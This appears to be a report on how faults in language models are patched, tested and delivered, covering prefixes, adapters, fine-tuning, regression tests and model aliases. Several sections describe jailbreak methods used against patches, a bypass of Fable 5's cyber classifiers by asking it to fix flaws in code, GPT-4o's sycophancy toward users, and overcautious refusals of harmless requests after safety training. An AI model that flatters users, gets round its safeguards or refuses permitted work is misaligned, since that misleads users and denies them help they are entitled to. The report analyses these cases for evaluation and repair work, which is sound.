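The prefix worked far better than the written instruction in every row. With it, Llama-2 was even less toxic than the teacher, possibly because the preferred answer in each pair was the least toxic of the teacher's 25 attempts. But in a later experiment in the same paper, Llama-2 with a toxicity patch gave toxic answers to 43% of prompts, so the 13% may have been luck.

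The repair was probably less effective than the bias figures suggest. Arif and colleagues also measured how unequal the probabilities of male and female words were, whether or not those words appeared in the text. On Vicuna-13B, this gap narrowed only from 0.45 to 0.43, while the teacher reached 0.14. The patched model had stopped writing gendered words, but most of its underlying bias remained.

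Two sample answers from the patched Vicuna-7B show a different problem. They contain no gendered words, but they have nothing to do with the prompts. One prompt asked the model to complete a sentence about a friend who likes grey, and the other a sentence about a friend who likes collecting. Both answers describe someone "very social and outgoing" who enjoys travelling, in nearly identical words.

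The harmfulness results need the most caution. A patch that made the model refuse everything would also score 0% on a test made up of dangerous requests. For all three models, the patched version and its teacher have the same perplexity, a measure of how predictable their text is to another model, to four decimal places. Identical refusals could explain this, but with some randomness in the choice of tokens I would expect small differences. Somebody should repeat this test.

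Effects on general knowledge varied by model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the toxicity patch lowered Llama-3's score by only 0.1 points and Llama-2's by 0.6, but Aya-23's fell from 49.4% to 44.0%.

Arif and colleagues tested their patches against three kinds of jailbreak: an automated attacker that rewrites its request after each refusal, a simplified version of an attack that appends nonsense text, and ready-made jailbreak prompts. All three succeeded every time on the original models and never on the patched ones. But the automated attacker had only five tries per request, while the people attacking Anthropic's classifiers made hundreds of thousands of attempts. Given the results in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a perfect score against such weak attacks is little evidence that a patch would stop a determined attacker who can study it. Arif and colleagues acknowledge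 that stronger adaptive attacks remain an open question. So does performance in long conversations, since the harmfulness training used sequences of at most 256 tokens. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can remove the prefix.

The comparison with software patches is weakest when there are several faults. Software users can normally install one fix after another and keep the benefit of each. Arif and colleagues trained one prefix on toxicity, then on bias, then on harmful requests. The share of prompts that drew toxic answers fell to 43% after the toxicity training but was back up to 85% after all three. When they trained a separate prefix for each fault, the share was 93% with the prefixes placed one after another and 99% with the prefixes averaged. With the averaged prefix, the model also refused fewer harmful requests than it had with no patch. With only two faults, the share still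 rose from 43% to 58%, whether or not the researchers mixed old examples into the new training. A vendor could use such a prefix for one urgent fault, but should not expect to keep that fix while adding others.

### Low-rank adapters

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, works inside the model by adding a correction to its weights, most of which are arranged in large tables. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains 16.8 million numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning can change all of them. An adapter keeps those numbers fixed and adds the product of two thin tables. At rank 16, one thin table has 4,096 rows and 16 columns and the other has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, so training sets only 131,072 numbers. The correction can affect every entry in the large table, but only in a limited set of patterns.

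Arif and colleagues trained adapters for Llama-2 on the same toxicity data as the prefix:

| Repair | Trained parameters | Size at 16 bits | Training time | Slower answers | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 0.2 million | 0.4 MB | 1.7 hours | 2.5% | 69% |
| Adapter, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 5 MB | 2.0 hours | 22.5% | 69% |
| Adapter, rank 16 | 40 million | 80 MB | 2.3 hours | 24% | 73% |

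(The sizes at 16 bits follow from the parameter counts.)

The larger adapter worked slightly better, and the difference in training time was small. The prefix's clearest advantage is that it runs faster than the adapter, but an operator can avoid the adapter's delay by permanently adding its correction to the model's weights. This produces an ordinary full-size checkpoint that runs as fast as the original.

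Training an adapter requires the same access to the weights as training a prefix. Developers who keep training the same adapter on new faults may lose earlier repairs. Because an adapter changes the computation throughout the model, its side effects may also be harder to predict.

### Retraining the weights

In full fine-tuning, the developer trains all the weights on corrective examples and publishes or deploys the resulting checkpoint. The new checkpoint is as large as the original, about 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters and over 140 GB for one with 72 billion.

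The training itself can be cheap. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues collected 2,949 dangerous requests and rewrote them with 18 styles of jailbreak. They gave the requests to four open-weight models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and paired each unsafe answer with a safe one from another model. They then trained on these pairs with DPO, this time changing the models' weights. About 2,000 pairs produced most of the improvement in three of the four models. The longest runs took 1.6 hours on one data-centre processor for the small models and 10.2 hours for the large ones, or about $3 and $20 at cloud prices.

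The researchers then tested the models on topics and jailbreak styles that had not appeared in the training. Attacks succeeded 10% to 30% less often, so the repair worked beyond the wordings it was trained on. But the jailbreaks came from a fixed list of existing ones, so the test does not show how the models would do against people looking for new ones.

The side effects depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-70B became the safest of the four, but after training on close to 4,000 examples it refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Its scores on multiple-choice tests hardly changed, although its written answers became much less like the reference answers. With 50,000 examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35% of the prompts in one harmless set and 70% in a harder one. Qwen-2.5-72B kept a stable refusal rate even with 100,000. A developer therefore cannot expect the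 same amount of training to have the same effect on a different model.

The low prices also exclude safety evaluations, which took 1,029 hours of running time across the whole project, compared with 45 hours for training.

More recently, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) automated the search for repairs in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They gave AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 one fault at a time to fix in small open-weight models. The ten faults included flattery, deception, hallucination and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one processor, and the agents kept trying for up to two days. The agents saw their scores on several tests but not the questions, and an extra test was hidden from them entirely. A repair was rejected if it significantly damaged the model's maths, general knowledge or ability to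 follow instructions.

For each of the ten faults, the best-scoring repair beat the unrepaired model on the hidden test. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not generalise, which suggests that developers should measure a fault in several ways before training against it. The agents were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model, so most of their methods used the faulty model's own outputs, sorted or corrected by rules. Such methods do not need a safe teacher, a requirement that limits the prefix method.

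In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to repair an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released model, with Anthropic's full training, reached 72%. The result is impressive for so little data, but the agent was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and the audit covered only the ten faults. Two of the three researchers work at Anthropic, which has an interest in showing that its models can do this work.

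Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one fault can worsen another, so in this experiment they rejected any repair that significantly worsened one of the ten faults. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks. This matters because developers keep training their models, and Arif and colleagues saw that a later repair can quickly undo an earlier one.

The most fundamental fix is to change the original training data or reward signals and train a new model. Usually only the developer can do this, and it takes the longest. The fix for the goblins, for example, came too late for GPT-5.5.

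### Inside the weights and around them

Retraining puts the repair inside the weights, so anyone who loads the new checkpoint gets it automatically. An operator might still choose the old checkpoint or remove the repair by further training, but cannot lose it by forgetting to load a file or turn on a setting, as could happen with a filter or an add-on patch.

System prompts, classifiers and prefixes are outside the weights. This hardly matters for a closed model, because the provider runs all the parts and can apply these repairs to every request. When the weights are downloaded, the operator has to copy the new prompt, find hardware for the classifier, or use serving software that accepts a prefix of raw numbers. An operator who wants the fault, or hasn't heard of the repair, will keep running the model without it.

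| Repair | Where it sits | Closed model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Around the weights | Applies to everyone using the provider's own products | Works only if the operator adds the text |
| Safeguard classifier | Around the weights | Screens all traffic that the provider sends through it | Works only if the operator runs it beside the model |
| Learned prefix | Around the weights | Provider can attach it to every request | Works only if the operator loads it |
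| Low-rank adapter | Around the weights as a separate file; inside once merged | Provider can load or merge it for everyone | Operator must load the adapter or download a merged checkpoint |
| Fine-tuned checkpoint | Inside the weights | Provider replaces the old checkpoint | Operator must download it; the repair then comes with the weights |
| New model trained on corrected data | Inside the weights | Provider moves users to it | Operator must download it and switch models |

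## Testing a fix before release

Programmers use regression testing, which means rerunning a stored set of tests after each change to check that whatever worked before still works. Developers of AI models do the same, but it is harder for them because a fix can change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the fault, and the same request can get a different answer each time.

### Why a fix can break something else

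A programmer can correct two lines of vLLM without changing the rest of the program, but training a model to correct one fault can change its other answers too, because largely the same weights produce all of them. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) reports that adjusting Llama-3-8B to state fewer falsehoods also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. At one strength of the adjustment, its score on a truthfulness test rose from 14% to 20%, while the success rate of harmful requests in one test set rose from under 1% to 28%. A milder adjustment hardly changed either number.

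Mahmoud and colleagues traced the effect to the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Some of the heads that contributed to false answers also contributed to refusals, so weakening them affected both. They also report a fine-tuning method that protects the refusals. A developer may therefore be able to avoid the trade-off, but only if they know to look for it.

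Even training on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small open-weight models on correct medical advice. The share of harmful requests refused fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning off. These figures are rough because the test had only 35 requests and Kaplan had not planned the comparisons in advance.

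Changes to a system prompt can also have side effects. On 16 April 2026 Anthropic added an instruction to its coding tool, Claude Code, to make the model less wordy. InfoQ (2026) reports that the instruction limited final answers to 100 words, and that weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. Broader tests later showed a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

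A higher average score can hide new errors. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of small open-weight models question by question. On 3,000 multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-8B scored 2.1 percentage points higher than Qwen2.5-7B. But it got 365 of the 1,245 questions wrong that the older model had got right, so it must have got about 428 right that the older model had got wrong. On school maths problems, the newer model got only 31 wrong of the 1,196 that the older model had got right.

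These were whole new versions, so a narrow repair should break much less. The old model had also given many of the lost multiple-choice answers with low confidence, and some were probably lucky guesses. Sheng and Lu looked for an easily computed signal that would predict which answers an update breaks, but none worked best across all tasks and models, so developers have to run the tests.

### What to test

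The developer first checks for the reported fault by repeating the original request many times, with the settings from the report, on both the old and the repaired version. The old version is needed for comparison because a fault that appears in one attempt out of fifty could seem to vanish by chance.

The next step is to test variants of the fault, such as rewordings, other languages and other styles of jailbreak. At least some of these should stay out of the training data, or the test will mostly measure whether the model has memorised the corrections. Chen, Wen and Kirchner hid one test from their repair agents for a similar reason.

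The developer also needs to test harmless requests that look like the dangerous ones, because a test made up only of dangerous requests would not show whether the model now refuses harmless ones. After a fix aimed at violence, for example, the model should still explain how to kill a process on a computer. Llama-3.1-70B became overcautious in this way after its safety training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples made models reject harmless requests.

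Finally, the developer tests the update on ordinary tasks, such as coding, maths and long conversations, and retests faults it has repaired before. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, recommend running each update against two sets of requests. One stays the same from version to version so that results can be compared. The other is new each time and differs from the requests the system has seen before, which helps to show whether the system also does well on unfamiliar requests.

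Test results can also depend on the model's settings. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful, and then measured how often the model turned down chances to gain resources or influence for itself. With reasoning on, it did so about as often as a model trained only on correct advice. The same weights did so 30 percentage points less often with reasoning off. Operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save money, so a developer that tests only the default setting could miss a fault that many users will encounter.

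Another model usually scores the answers, because there are too many for people to read. This works less well when a fix has damaged the repaired model's ability to write sensibly. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuned models sometimes responded to safety prompts with incoherent text, and that automated judges were unreliable on such text. Conclusions about whether fine-tuning had made a model less safe could also change with the test set or the judge. A developer should therefore check separately whether an answer is safe and whether it makes sense. The second check would have caught the patched Vicuna-7B, which avoided gendered words by ignoring the question.

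### Measuring drift between two versions

With both versions' results in hand, the developer needs to summarise how much has changed. Abbas and colleagues propose a simple statistic for this, the probability that the two versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\big]$$

Here *x* is a request drawn from 𝒟, the mix of requests that the system receives, and *g_t* gives the type of outcome that version *t* produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. To estimate drift, the developer runs both versions on the regression set and counts how often the types of outcome differ. If they differ on 30 of 1,000 requests, the estimated drift is 3%.

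Drift doesn't show whether a change was good. It is 3% whether the new version refuses 30 dangerous requests that the old one answered or 30 harmless ones. Abbas and colleagues treat nonzero drift only as a reason to inspect the requests that the two versions handled differently. *AgentDevel* (2026), which describes a release process for AI agents, counts cases that went from pass to fail separately from cases that went from fail to pass.

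Drift also misses changes in the content of an answer. If the old version gives the right dose of a medicine and the new version gives the wrong one, drift stays at zero because both versions answered. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend scoring correctness as well. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test drift on a real update.

The same version of a model can also give a different result when asked the same thing again. Kaplan cites a study in which this happened in 2.8% of cases for GPT-3.5 and 7.0% for GPT-4, so measured drift of 3% might not reflect a real change. Kaplan suggests a null test, in which the tester runs the unchanged model twice and compares the two sets of answers to see how much apparent drift is noise.

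The noise also limits how small a change a test can detect. With 30 questions in six wordings each, Kaplan could reliably detect a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, but in models whose answers varied more, the shift had to be 6.5 to 11 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many questions. Most of the noise came from the tested models and little from the judge, so a better judge would not help much.

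### How many trials are enough

Suppose a developer tries a repaired model 300 times and the fault never appears. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a model fails 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A developer who sees none can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after *n* trials without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 trials. On a service with a million relevant requests a day, even a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 failures a day.

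The 1% limit assumes that the trials are independent. A developer might get 300 trials by writing 50 questions in six wordings each, but a model that handles one wording well will probably handle the others well too. In Kaplan's data, this similarity multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. In that worst case, 300 replies would carry roughly as much information as 100 independent ones, and the limit would be nearer 3% than 1%.

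The limit also applies only to requests like those in the test. An attacker does not choose requests at random and needs only one that works, so 3,000 clean trials are weak evidence of what a determined attacker could do.

Comparing two small failure rates takes even more data. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each version.

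### Blocking harmless requests

Filters have a different statistical problem, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. In a million requests:

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | about 5,000 |

The filter blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. About 98% of the people it stops have done nothing wrong.

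A typical test would not make this obvious. If the developer used 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests, the filter would block 990 of the harmful ones and 5 of the harmless ones, which looks excellent. The developer has to combine the error rates with an estimate of how common harmful requests are in real traffic, or run the filter on real traffic without letting it block anything and count the alarms.

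Cutting the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.05% would bring the ratio down to about five to one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is that low, the developer would need about 6,000 varied harmless requests with no wrongful block among them. Whether five or fifty to one is acceptable depends on the harm. Fifty wrongful blocks might be a reasonable price for stopping one request for help with a biological weapon, but not for stopping an insult. (Wrongly blocked requests were also a side effect of the Fable 5 fix.)

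### Release gates

Test results help only if someone acts on them. A release gate is a rule, set in advance, that stops an update when its results fall short. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose gates for companies that build products on a hosted model and have to cope with the provider's updates. The procedure has four steps:

1. The company writes "production contracts", which are measurable rules for what the model must do in its product.
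2. It sorts its test prompts into categories by risk and runs each prompt several times. It records the results together with the prompt, the model's name and the date.
3. It calculates a separate result for each category and compares it with the threshold in the contract.
4. If any category misses its threshold, the company holds the update for review. It can then change its prompts, revise the workflow or switch to a fallback, and test again.

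Their example is an assistant that writes code for databases. The gate might require it to pass more than 95% of the database code tests, as well as certain compulsory tests. All its JSON output, a format that other programs read, would have to be valid, and none of its code could fail a security check. Because each category has its own threshold, better database code cannot compensate for a new security hole.

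Chishti and colleagues have tried this only on a small scale. They wrote 25 prompts and ran each three to five times by hand on seven Claude models, through the ordinary web interface. They chose the thresholds by intuition. The tests found differences that could be lost in an overall score. Code for databases and logins was mostly stable from model to model, while output for tasks that required JSON changed more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when one prompt called for Python.

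The trial did not measure how many bad updates a gate would stop or how many good ones it would delay. Several comparisons were between a small model and a large one, which is not really an update. In one case, a function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day and failed one the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest that Anthropic had changed something without announcing it, but the failure could also have been chance, since they saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another.

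The strictest thresholds are also hard to verify. If a prompt succeeds in all five test runs, its failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Meeting a requirement of "100% valid" therefore only means that the company saw no failures in its test runs. The requirement is still useful, but a company that cannot tolerate invalid JSON should also have ordinary code check each output before using it.

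Developers can also use gates on their own updates. *Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that does this for text classifiers. In a pilot with 81 comparisons between versions, it flagged 16 regressions and classed 11 of them as serious enough to block a release. Classifiers are easier to test than chatbots because their output is a label, while a chatbot's answer can go wrong in ways nobody has written a test for.

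### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

This is roughly what happened with GPT-4o. The faulty update was meant to improve the model generally, not to repair it, but it went through the kind of testing a repair would. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company released a version that flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

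The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so the thumbs-up data probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

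Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

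The warning came from expert testers, who talk with each new model before release. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test was particularly weak evidence in this case. It measured whether users approved of the answers, and training on users' approval had helped cause the fault. A more flattering model could be expected to do well. The drift statistic would probably have missed the problem too, since both versions answered the same requests and only the content of the answers changed.

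OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from early usage and users' feedback. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people may have used the faulty version in those few days.

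OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or testers' impressions. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It had not announced this update in advance, and it promised to announce even subtle ones in future and list their known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments a few days after an embarrassing failure, and it has since retired GPT-4o. But letting a tester's impression block a launch seems right, because no company can write a test for every fault in advance.

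### Who does the testing

The developer of a closed model can test a fix once for all its users. It can spread the cost over millions of them, so it can afford thousands of trials, expert testers and a test on live traffic. But it has to guess what matters to its customers. An insurer may rely on the model to fill in a form in exactly one way, and the developer has probably never seen that form. Developers can struggle to find problems even in their own products. When users complained about Anthropic's Claude Code in the spring of 2026, neither staff use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems at first.

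Customers can fill part of this gap by running their own tests, as Chishti and colleagues propose. But to test an update before it reaches their users, they need the provider to tell them about it and keep the old version available for a while.

A self-hoster is in a better position to test a fix. The old checkpoint keeps running until someone replaces it, so the self-hoster can load the new one on another machine, run a month of its own requests through both and compare the answers. It can also inspect the model's internals. Sheng and Lu studied signals that require this access and tried using them to send the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. Accuracy clearly improved in only one of three trials, so this method is not yet a substitute for testing.

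Kaplan's readings from inside Qwen showed the shift that reasoning had hidden. But training on correct advice moved one of those readings about twice as far as the harmful content did afterward, without making the model behave worse. A self-hoster who relied on that reading alone might reject a good update.

The self-hoster also has to pay for the testing. Running a few thousand requests through two versions of a small model is cheap, but writing varied questions, deciding what counts as a correct answer and reading the disputed ones takes skilled people's time. Testing can easily cost more than the repair, as it did for Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues. A bank may consider this a normal expense, but a small charity that runs one model on one machine will probably try only a few familiar prompts, or keep the old checkpoint with its known fault.

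Self-hosters also duplicate much of this testing. If 500 of them want to know whether a new checkpoint is worse at arithmetic, one test would be enough for all of them. The developer could publish its regression results with each checkpoint, or a host could test the new weights once for all its customers. Each self-hoster would then need to test only its own tasks and any prompts, compression or fine-tuning it has added.

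## Delivering a fix to a closed model

Once a fix has passed its tests, the developer of a closed model can deliver it without customers having to install anything. Customers can still choose whether to get new weights automatically through the model name they use in their requests, but other kinds of change can affect them whichever name they use.

### Releasing in stages

A provider usually starts by loading the new version on some of its servers and sending them a small share of requests. Staff compare errors, speed and complaints with those for the old version. If the results look good, they raise the share in steps until the new version handles every request. Otherwise, they return those requests to the old version, which is quick as long as some servers still have it loaded.

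A staged rollout helps only if each stage lasts long enough for a fault to show. OpenAI finished rolling out its sycophantic GPT-4o update on the second day and saw the problem clearly two days later. Each stage also needs enough requests to reveal rare faults. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a stage of 20,000 requests would contain about two examples, and someone would still have to notice them.

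A provider can also stage a release by customer. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos 5, a model with few restrictions on hacking, to a small group of trusted partners, and released the same underlying model to everyone else as Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards.

### Aliases and snapshots

A program that uses a model through an API must name the model in each request. The name can be an alias, which the provider may point to a newer version, or identify a snapshot, which the provider says it will not change. Choosing a snapshot is called pinning.

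Aliases and fixed snapshots can have similar names. Anthropic explains in its documentation that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed snapshot, because the company changed its naming system with the 4.6 generation. It calls the belief that the newer names are also redirected to newer snapshots "a common misconception". Customers can check a name by sending it to the service described in Anthropic's *Get a Model*, which returns the model ID behind an alias.

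When a provider moves an alias, everyone who uses it gets the new weights with their next request. These changes can be frequent and large. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) documents ten releases in nineteen months behind the name "deepseek-chat". Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice through the same alias, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

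For this reason, *LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) lists the failure to pin a version among poor coding practices. A program that relies on an alias may work when its author tests it and later break even though no one has changed the code.

A customer who pins a snapshot misses later fixes until they switch to a newer one. Suppose a provider retrains a model to stop it from inventing legal citations and publishes the result as a new snapshot. Users of the alias get the fix at once, but a law firm that pinned the old snapshot doesn't get it until someone changes the model name in the firm's software. A self-hoster with an old checkpoint is in a similar position, but the provider of a closed model, unlike the developer of an open-weight one, can see which accounts use the old snapshot, write to them, and eventually shut the snapshot down.

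A version number in a model's name does not guarantee that the name is pinned to that version. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, reports that on 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google recorded the change in its public changelog, but a customer who looked only at the model's responses would not have learned of it.

### Changes that leave the name alone

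Many fixes leave the model's weights unchanged. The provider can retrain a safeguard classifier, change how it routes requests to servers, or update the serving software. These changes normally apply to pinned snapshots too.

The same is true of faults in this machinery. If a provider sets up one group of servers with the wrong decoding settings, customers whose requests go to those servers will get worse answers even though the weights are fine. Other customers will see nothing wrong, and the same customer may get a good answer a minute later. The provider can fix this for everyone by correcting the settings, without announcing a new snapshot. The fault is hard to report because whoever finds it cannot see which servers answered.

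Providers acknowledge that the systems around a model change. According to Facchini, OpenAI's documentation states that its infrastructure configuration changes a few times a year, which can alter a model's output. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" of an existing model ID, but excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings. Facchini checked the contracts of five providers and one host and found none that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes.

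| What the provider changes | Customer using an alias | Customer using a pinned snapshot | Does the requested name change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gets the change when the provider moves the alias | Gets it only after switching to a new name | Only for the pinned customer |
| System prompt in the provider's own app | Gets it in the app; API requests stay the same | Gets it in the app; API requests stay the same | No |
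| Safeguard classifier | Gets it at once | Gets it at once | No |
| Routing, serving software or hardware | Gets it at once | Gets it at once | No |

This also limits what customers can undo. If the provider still offers the old snapshot, a customer who dislikes the new one can switch back by changing a line of code, but only the provider can reverse a change to a classifier or a server.

### Delivery through cloud partners

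Many companies use closed models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of the developer's own API. The developer then has to get each new version to every partner, and customers may have to request it by a different name. For example, Anthropic puts a hyphen before the date in a snapshot's name on its own API and an @ sign before it on Google Cloud. Anthropic's *Model configuration* tells users of its coding tool to enter an "inference profile" on Amazon Bedrock and a "deployment name" on Microsoft Foundry. Amazon also sells access by a second route, for which AWS's *Available models* lists the same names as Anthropic's own API uses.

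The partner may also add its own layers. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure filters content by default when it serves GPT-5 models, in a way that OpenAI's own API does not. Fixing one company's filter would presumably not change the other's, so customers of the two services could report different faults even when both services run the same weights.

The services also retire models on different dates. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Customers who depend on the model may welcome the extra 143 days, but during that time Anthropic's own API no longer accurately shows which of its models are in use.

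### The Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic delivered a fix for Claude Fable 5 outside the model's weights, and a government order interrupted the process. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June 2026 with classifiers meant to block help with cyberattacks. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless too. With this "safety margin", as Anthropic calls it, a user who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only material that was never very dangerous. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any of the company's earlier models.

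Amazon researchers soon found a way past the classifiers, and on 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic as receiving the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time. He had a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. It received its last answer just before 9:58 pm and, a minute later, an error message with instructions to use the older Opus 4.8 instead. His access ended a little over four and a half hours after the order, including whatever time Anthropic spent deciding how to comply.

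### How serious was it?

Anthropic argued that the order responded to a minor problem. In the statement Willison quotes, it described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few simple vulnerabilities, all already known. Anthropic later repeated the work with other models and found that even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model, could write the single exploit in Amazon's report. It concluded that the technique had entered the safety margin but had not gone beyond it.

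The government's case is harder to assess. According to Anthropic, the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and by 12 June the government had provided only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic also says that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong. If so, the technical grounds for taking the model away look weak.

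However, this evidence comes from the company whose product was at stake. Its comparison shows that weaker models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, but not what Fable 5 would have done with the same technique on harder code, where a stronger model should have the advantage. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the advanced abilities of Mythos 5. This may be right, but outsiders have no evidence for it beyond Anthropic's statement. Based on what is public, "minor" seems the more likely description, with some room for doubt.

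### What the fix did and what the order did

Anthropic says its new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The second claim matters because attackers can try repeatedly. If exactly 1% of attempts got through, independently of one another, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. The 99% figure also covers only the reported technique, not variants of it.

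The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic did not publish how often this happens, so outsiders cannot weigh this drawback against the benefit. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the restrictions at the first launch. When the classifier blocks a request, users see a notice and Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answers instead.

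The government order, by contrast, stopped all use of Fable 5, including harmless use, and did not directly improve the safeguards. It also took Mythos 5 offline, although the bypass concerned safeguards that Anthropic had added to Fable 5. Other models that could find these vulnerabilities stayed online. The order's main security benefit was to prevent further use of the bypass on Fable 5 until Anthropic had a fix. How much this benefit mattered depends on how dangerous the bypass was.

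The order probably also made the fix a higher priority, and Anthropic worked on it with the government. But the government's decisions determined when the models returned, so the 19 days offline do not measure how long the repair took. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, after the government approved it, and the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services the next day and promised to do the same on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible. Anthropic's account does not include the date when the classifier was ready. Since a classifier is separate from the weights, Anthropic could presumably have added it while the model was running.

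The model returned with the same weights and name. A company that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June and again on 2 July could have found that some coding requests now went to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had announced the change and its date, but a customer could not have learned of it from the model's name.

### What providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall tried to measure how well outsiders can follow such changes. They scored nine companies that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on what each publishes about versions, changes, retirement and safety tests. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI got the most points, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere got 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because two of the points did not apply to it.

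The individual answers are more informative than the totals:

| What the provider offers | Providers |
|---|---|
| Dated or otherwise versioned names in the API | 9 of 9 |
| Public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Published safety measurements | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Release notes that flag changes relevant to safety | 2 of 9 |
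| A way to tie the model being served to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

Providers announce new models and prices much more reliably than changes to existing models. The chat products are even less transparent than the APIs. None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

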